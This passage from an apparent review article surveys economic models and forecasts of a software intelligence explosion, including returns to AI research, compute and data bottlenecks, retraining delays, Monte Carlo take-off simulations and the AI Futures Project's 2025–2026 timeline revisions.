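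A tenfold yearly gain would roughly double the estimates of r for language models, but dependence on scale would reduce them by an unknown amount. After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before, but still possible.

Nearly all of these figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of using a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because of cheaper hardware. Nobody has yet estimated r for the efficiency of using a model.

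### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried a calculation that doesn't assume full automation. They asked how much each improvement in AI would have to help AI research for progress to keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

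r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the last factor at 6.5, based on how scores have risen with computing power, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

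Tripling efficiency in a year adds about seven points. To keep up that pace without outside help, the better AI has to triple research effort by itself, and seven successive gains of about 15% come close to that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

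The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit. A gain on the tasks people do with AI also speeds up research as a whole by less, so 9% is a generous average.

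The average of 9% may hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points had contributed nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and even the average would exceed it. The calculation is therefore more useful for tracking the feedback loop than for proving that it is still too weak.

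Like the estimates of r, this calculation assumes that returns to AI labour diminish in the same way as returns to human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that casts doubt on this, in which the AI evaluation group METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress had nearly stopped by the time each run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements for longer. If this holds for AI research generally, estimates based on human researchers overstate what the same amount of AI effort would achieve.

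### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single index also hides differences between kinds of ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could keep getting better at making algorithms more efficient while its usefulness to hospitals or construction firms improved at an ordinary pace.

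For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in efficiency must continue to improve them. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes further improvements arrive 1.2% faster. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.2 is above 1. But if the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows even as the algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. This could happen if practical work requires data that AI research doesn't produce.

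Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work where computers can quickly check the results, such as programming and much of mathematics. It could also become broad. For instance, an AI system optimized only for higher test scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything else.

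## Limits from computing power, data, hard tasks and time

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if nothing else holds AI research back. Automated researchers would still need computers for experiments and data to train their successors. They may also be unable to do some tasks or speed up some steps.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method is better without training models with it and comparing the results, which takes computing power. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the sceptic's argument before trying to answer it. In that argument, millions of AI systems doing research could get more out of the available chips, but only up to a point. After that, the number of experiments would stop growing, while each new idea would take more experiments to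 find than the last, so progress would slow.

Economists can make this argument exact with a formula for combining two inputs that partly replace each other. They call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, with today's level of each set to 1. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a fixed amount of one caps output however much the other grows.

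Suppose both weights are ½, computing power stays at 1 and AI labour grows without limit. With ρ at −0.2, the labour term L^−0.2 shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y = (½)^(−5) = 32

An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would therefore speed up progress at most 32-fold. With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is −2 and the limit is 4-fold. With ρ at 0, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which has no ceiling. The table gives the speed-up for smaller amounts of labour.

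| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 4 |

Davidson was answering critics who had used an estimate from American manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.4 and the ceiling at roughly sixfold. Other estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about twofold to 100-fold.

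He doubts that such estimates reveal much about extremes. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. Economists chose the formula largely for its convenient mathematics, and nobody has tested it over that range. At the limit it must be wrong, because enough AI workers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Human firms need years to do this, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only weeks. And the data cover only additional workers, not cleverer or quicker ones.

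Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, because he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. This is a judgement, based partly on asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help. They could run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every piece of software. He admits that a sceptic can simply accept a low ceiling. He also says that the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this understates the difference, since the table already shows a threefold gap at 1,000-fold.

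His best objection is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so the formula gives twice the research for any value of ρ. This removes the ceiling, so the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1.

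Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and better algorithms don't create more of those. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen for a decade, apparently without slowing progress. This is a good reply, but larger training runs may have supplied much of that progress by making a few old ideas work better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) has since conceded the point. If software would have improved half as fast with training runs of constant size, r is half what people have estimated, which could well prevent an explosion.

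Davidson and Anson Ho of Epoch AI disagree about how much computing power limits software progress, but their estimates overlap. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software efficiency could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Ho, who expects computing power to be a strong bottleneck, gives roughly 15% for a rise that large in a year.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

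The only direct attempt to measure how well labour replaces computing power in AI research is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale. They first worked out what an explosion requires if the stock of chips stays fixed:

- With an elasticity above 1, λ/β must be above 1, the familiar condition on r.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, λ/β multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1.
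- With an elasticity below 1, β must be negative, so that new ideas get easier to find as progress accumulates.

The last condition is hard to believe. If it held, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and computing power for the research it wants to do. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company should use more computing power per employee, and the size of that shift gives the elasticity.

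In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and raw computing power is 2.58. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use about 2.6% more computing power per employee, which would make the two inputs strong substitutes. The other model replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research computing power by the computing power used for training. Its elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

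The models disagree because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on calculations as the price fell, as they would if computing power could replace people. Experiments became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to them, as they would if people could not replace experiments.

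Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, so the fact that the second model explains 98% of the variation is hardly evidence for it. The baseline model has better data but is sensitive to how one prices computing. In one check, the elasticity drops to 0.89, just below the threshold.

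Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly. To decide between their models, a trial would have to vary the size of the experiments as well as the number of researchers. Organisers could give matched teams the same total computing power, with some teams running a few large experiments and the rest only many small ones. They could then test every team's best ideas in a large training run. The baseline model would be closer to the truth if the ideas from small experiments held up in that run, but if they failed, frontier experiments would be the constraint. Adding researchers to some teams in each group would show how far extra labour makes up for missing experiments.

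Assuming a fixed stock of chips is a simplification. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In the formula, doubling the computing power doubles the ceiling. Growth like this would make little difference to an explosion lasting three months but a large difference to one lasting three years.

### Running out of human examples

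Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* reports that the research group estimates the supply of high-quality text at 300 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies would exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032.

The shortage of text is less of a threat to an intelligence explosion than it might seem. Forethought points out that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so the feedback loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a bigger worry, because much of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from better data.

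Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released nearly six years apart. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most of the well-known algorithmic improvements of recent years. Companies used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter these heavily and add synthetic data, which is training examples written by another model. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing power that model had needed.

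Such figures overstate the small model's efficiency because they leave out the resources used to build the teacher. They also don't explain how the best model improves, since it has no better model to copy. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes tests on small models and adds that larger models might gain less from careful data selection, because they have room to absorb poor data as well as good. Epoch AI concludes that better data and larger training runs both played an important part, though it isn't sure that together they account for all of the gains.

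If better data is the main source of progress, computing power may be less of a bottleneck, and Epoch AI raises the possibility of an explosion that comes just from building better training tasks. But somebody has to produce the better data, and so far companies have mostly got it from people. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and start-ups turn existing software into exercises in which an AI system has to rebuild it. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, companies can no longer get better data this way.

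One way past this point is to train on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that pass. Because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, the successful attempts can be better than any human example. This has worked well in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to research judgement, because nobody can check within an hour whether a line of research was worth starting. Forethought also notes that skills learned this way still transfer rather poorly to other tasks. Automating AI research might therefore require special training tasks for most parts of the job, which Forethought accepts could significantly delay the start of an intelligence explosion.

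It predicts a much smaller effect once the explosion is under way. Manufacturing data from scratch would lengthen each step by about the same proportion, so progress would still speed up. For example, three successive improvements that would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months if each took 50% longer.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a third with each step, it would cancel the acceleration, and every step would take 18 months. Forethought has no measurements that rule this out. Its best evidence is that training data has come close to the level of top experts in many areas, plausibly without slowing progress in those areas.

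Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". AI systems understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. An AI system that invented a successor would start with no such material, and today's models learn badly from a few examples, so it could be better than people at using existing methods but worse at using its own inventions. It would have to write a large library of examples or find a way to learn from fewer. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

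After that, AI would still have to learn the rest of the world's jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be more than enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, and Forethought expects AI research to produce one. A chess program can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method, so a method that researchers develop on computer tasks might also work on practical ones. The resulting forecast that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion is much weaker, because it relies on a learning method that nobody has invented yet and on companies handing over records that many of them regard as their main advantage over rivals.

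### Weak links

Even with plenty of computing power and data, AI may be unable to do some necessary tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Jones is the economist whose 1995 equation underlies most models of AI that improves AI. He and Tonetti treat production as a long list of tasks and combine them with the substitution formula, using an elasticity below 1. Every task is then a weak link, because the scarcest task limits total output.

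A small example shows why the gains arrive so late. With an elasticity of ½ and four tasks, the formula becomes

output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + 1/Y₄)

If each of four tasks has a capacity of 40, output is 10. Automating the first task, which makes its capacity unlimited, raises output to 13.3. Automating the second raises it to 20, and the third to 40. Output is then only four times its original level, even though three-quarters of the tasks are automated. Automating the last task makes output infinite.

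Jones and Tonetti tested the idea against American data. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

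In their model's projections, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060, when the last weak links have gone.

This is a strong argument against expecting national income to soar as soon as AI becomes good at most office work. It is weaker when applied to AI research, which is a small part of the economy and is done largely on computers. Both versions of the forecast also base their speed of automation on the past, when engineers had to design a new machine or program for each kind of task. A system that could learn new tasks by itself might remove the remaining weak links much faster.

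Weak links may limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that breaking one link can damage the entire chain. An AI system that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to economic growth, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system.

### Linked feedback loops

A feedback loop that is too weak to produce an explosion by itself may get help from others. Suppose automated researchers work on both software and chip design. Better software lets each chip run more of them, and better chips do the same, so the supply of research labour grows at the combined rate of the two. Software then improves r₁ times as fast as the supply of labour and chips improve r₂ times as fast, where r₁ and r₂ are the returns to research in each field. Growth in labour therefore produces further growth r₁ +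 r₂ times as large, and progress accelerates if

r₁ + r₂ > 1

With returns of 0.7 in software and 0.4 in chips, neither field could explode alone, but together they could.

Davidson and colleagues built a general version of this model with many fields of research. Discoveries in one field help the others, and automation makes each field more responsive to them. They added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. As in the two-field example, the outcome depends on whether all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses this condition in terms of money, as a requirement that each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

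In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields lead to a singularity within six years. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest forecast, infinite income is more than thirty years away. The forecasts differ mainly because Davidson and colleagues start counting when AI can already do all software research, while Jones and Tonetti include the decades it takes to automate the hard tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change their result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

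Linked feedback loops also weaken objections that assume a fixed stock of chips. However, an intelligence explosion that depends on hardware gains will be slower, because the hardware loop takes much longer.

### The months a training run takes

According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), training a leading model took about three months. Emberson and Edelman, cited by Chan and colleagues, forecast that same year that the longest training runs would stop getting longer by around 2027. Unless training becomes much shorter, it limits how far the time between model generations can fall.

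Forethought argues that AI companies can use part of their software gains to train models faster. Normally, a company uses a twofold gain in efficiency to train a more capable model. It could instead train a model as capable as its current one in half the time. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after about six doublings rather than five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

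Retraining slows faster explosions by a larger proportion. If research speed would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, with retraining it doubles after two. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, where research speed doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, the same adjustment would delay the tenfold speed-up from about month 17 to about month 23.

All this assumes that training times shrank gradually as AI took over the research. If full automation arrives suddenly, the first training runs are still long, so the delay is greater. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet where software initially improves about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the months until efficiency becomes infinite, which is only a convenient endpoint.

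| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining doubles or triples the time in most of these cases but doesn't stop the acceleration in any of them. If the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion in under ten months would require extreme assumptions. The delay could be shorter, because some improvements, such as better tools or cheaper ways of running a finished model, need no retraining. It could also be much longer, because the calculations assume companies can always finish a run faster by spreading it over more chips.

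### How many researchers can work at once

Some of the calculations in training have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and this sequence can be shortened with faster chips but not with more of them. Trammell calls this serial depth and counts it as one of two reasons why research can't absorb unlimited numbers of AI workers. Trying every possible model at once instead of training one isn't feasible, because there are too many. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, storing all the possible models would take up so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

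The other reason is coordination, since research teams can duplicate each other's work. AIs doing research have some advantages here, because new copies can start work already knowing everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when machines replace people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

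To measure how fast the limit on the number of useful researchers can rise, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making a small language model train more efficiently. Researchers would record the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, then repeat the test with better coordination software to see how quickly that size changes.

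## Simulations and dated scenarios of take-off

Nobody knows how quickly research returns diminish, how far software can improve or how much a large team of AI agents would speed up research. Some forecasters therefore estimate the probability of a fast take-off with Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each unknown a range instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each range, uses equations to calculate how fast AI progresses, and repeats this many times with new draws. If 600 out of 1,000 runs produce three years of progress within one year, the estimated probability of that outcome is 60%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the ranges and equations that people choose.

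### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of take-off based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He used estimates based on the human brain for the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, then guessed how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20% of them. He defined take-off as the time it takes to get from the 20% level to the 100% level.

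Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. But AI would take over more and more software and hardware research along the way, and its success would attract investment, so effective compute would grow faster and close the gap sooner. Davidson gave roughly even odds that the crossing would take less than three years, and about a one in four chance that it would take less than one.

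With its original settings, Davidson's model projects that AI could do everything by 2040, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published that work together with a review of earlier models. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

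### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts later, once AI has automated all AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, so only software improves. The results depend mostly on three inputs.

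The first is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden's range is 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. Their growth equation suggested about 15, because 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8-fold and thinking 30 times as fast would speed it up another 5.5-fold. Survey answers from five AI researchers implied 10 or 28, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

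The second input, r, is the returns to research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. The median comes from the estimate for computer vision, adjusted up to 4 and then down to 1.2 for much the same reasons as in Forethought's earlier analysis.

The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. They put this at 6 to 16 factors of ten in training efficiency, based on how much less computing the human brain needs to learn and on guesses about how much better than the brain a machine could be. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

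The simulation samples the first two inputs log-uniformly, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. It samples the distance to the ceiling uniformly. Each run then follows the standard research equation, one doubling of software at a time. The median λ, which already allows for the fixed supply of experiments, is 0.3. With that λ and an r of 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

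| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which Davidson and Houlden compare with the progress made in the three years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They measure progress by the recent combined pace of hardware and software, and assume that each contributed half. Software alone must therefore make six years of its usual progress to count as three.

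They ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, and round the results to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, though even one figure may be too precise. They also put the chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump at about 60%, but this follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r. When equal ratios are equally likely, 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. A range centred on 1 would have given 50%.

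Davidson and Houlden are most worried about their estimate of the distance to the ceiling, which is largely a guess. They also assume smooth progress, so the model leaves out a breakthrough that changes how AI works and the chance that current methods stop improving soon after full automation. In a variant that begins before full automation, with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, the chance of ten years' progress in one nearly doubles, from 18% to 32%. They consider their conclusion unchanged because that outcome is still less likely than not, but the increase matters to anyone preparing for the extreme case.

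### Changing one input at a time

The published steps give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year when every input is at its median. The table shows the most progress in any one year if one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Range | Years of progress at the low end | Years of progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
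| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 (the ceiling) |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| λ, with r held fixed | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The returns to research and the initial speed-up affect the results far more than the ceiling on software progress does, although Davidson and Houlden trust their estimate of the ceiling least. The ceiling matters most in the extreme runs, because a run can't produce ten years of progress if software reaches its limit after six years' worth.

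The median run is also less explosive than its total suggests. If software ran at eight times its recent pace for a year, without accelerating further, it would produce 4 of the 4.4 years of progress. The feedback loop adds the other 0.4. Acceleration stops in less than five months, when r drops below 1, and the pace is below its starting level by the end of the year. Someone who expects this result is mostly forecasting a large jump in the number and speed of researchers, so the forecast depends on how much those researchers can achieve without more chips. A forecast of ten years of progress in one year depends much more on the feedback loop.

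### Chips and factories

Hardware would probably not stay fixed for long. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops: AI improves its own software, AI designs better chips, and AI-controlled robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
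|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The software loop would probably start first, followed by chip design and then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already have the records of their own work. Chip designers rely more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and they have to test their ideas physically. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

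The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating. If robots could do everything needed to make more robots and factories, twice as many robots would build twice as much, so the returns would be exactly 1. Any improvement in the robots would then raise the returns above 1, unless raw materials became too hard to extract. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the first two loops combined and 90% with all three.

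Adding loops also makes the possible explosion bigger. Software and chip technology together could raise effective compute 10¹⁸-fold. Adding chip production would bring this to 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold if people captured all of the sun's energy. These figures come from physical limits and very rough guesses, so they are outer bounds. Even so, they show that explosive growth could resume after a software explosion fizzles out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and the hardware loops start a slower explosion later.

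Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out the economy that would have to pay for those factories. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, includes one. Like Davidson's 2023 model, it uses effective compute to calculate how many tasks AI can do. Simulated investors then decide how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, research and ordinary equipment, which creates a feedback loop between output and automation. GATE also makes very rapid expansion expensive, which limits how quickly the economy can shift towards building data centres.

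According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings lead to full automation in 2034. GATE is more useful for studying the years before that date than after it, since neither its developers nor Davidson claimed their models handle progress after full automation well.

### The *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, supported by forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that can do almost everything. Their median estimates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was more plausible than a very early arrival.

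Their take-off forecast begins with a superhuman coder, which can do all of a company's programming. The next stage is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than those people, and then by superintelligence in every field. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help, then divided that time by a speed-up multiplier. The multiplier is 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

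For example, suppose people alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. At a constant fivefold speed-up, this step takes nearly ten months. If the speed-up rises smoothly from fivefold to 25-fold as the work advances, the step takes under five months. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027, the researcher by September and superintelligence around the end of the year.

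The method is easy to follow, and people can disagree about one step without rejecting the others. Its weakness is that nobody has seen a superhuman researcher, so nobody can measure how much faster than people it would work. The human-only times are just as hard to check, because they describe how long people would need to build something they may never build unaided.

### A slower model and faster forecasts

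The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with a three-part model. The first part forecasts when AI will automate coding. It does this by extrapolating the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by AI at a given success rate. The second part covers "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The third follows progress after AI has surpassed human researchers at both coding and research taste.

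With median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project traced the five years to particular changes:

- About two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before full automation. The old model had ignored the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems.
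- About one year came from updated settings, mostly for how time horizons grow.
- About one year came from slower growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.

So most of the delay came from correcting the model, not from disappointing progress in AI. The assumption about how time horizons grow matters as much as all of these together. In Kokotajlo's version, they grow super-exponentially and AI automates coding in 2029. If growth is exponential instead and the other settings stay the same, this happens in 2034.

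The new model also gives a lower probability of a fast take-off. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone makes each doubling take 20% longer than the one before, although doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The simulations of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60% by judgement, largely because the model leaves out automated chip research and production.

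Within a year, the group moved its dates forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

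In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that automated coding would mean a speed-up of about 20. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts automated coding in roughly May 2028. If the excess doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be late 2027.

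Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but the agreement is weak evidence because all three methods follow the same recent AI systems and the same person chose the settings for each. The update also added simulations of the training runs each new model needs, which made the simulated take-off somewhat slower.

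### The November revision

Three months later, one outside report changed the forecasts more than all of this modelling had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

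In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

Restricting the old model to simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 gave a new median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because a higher starting point means that the speed-up has been growing less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

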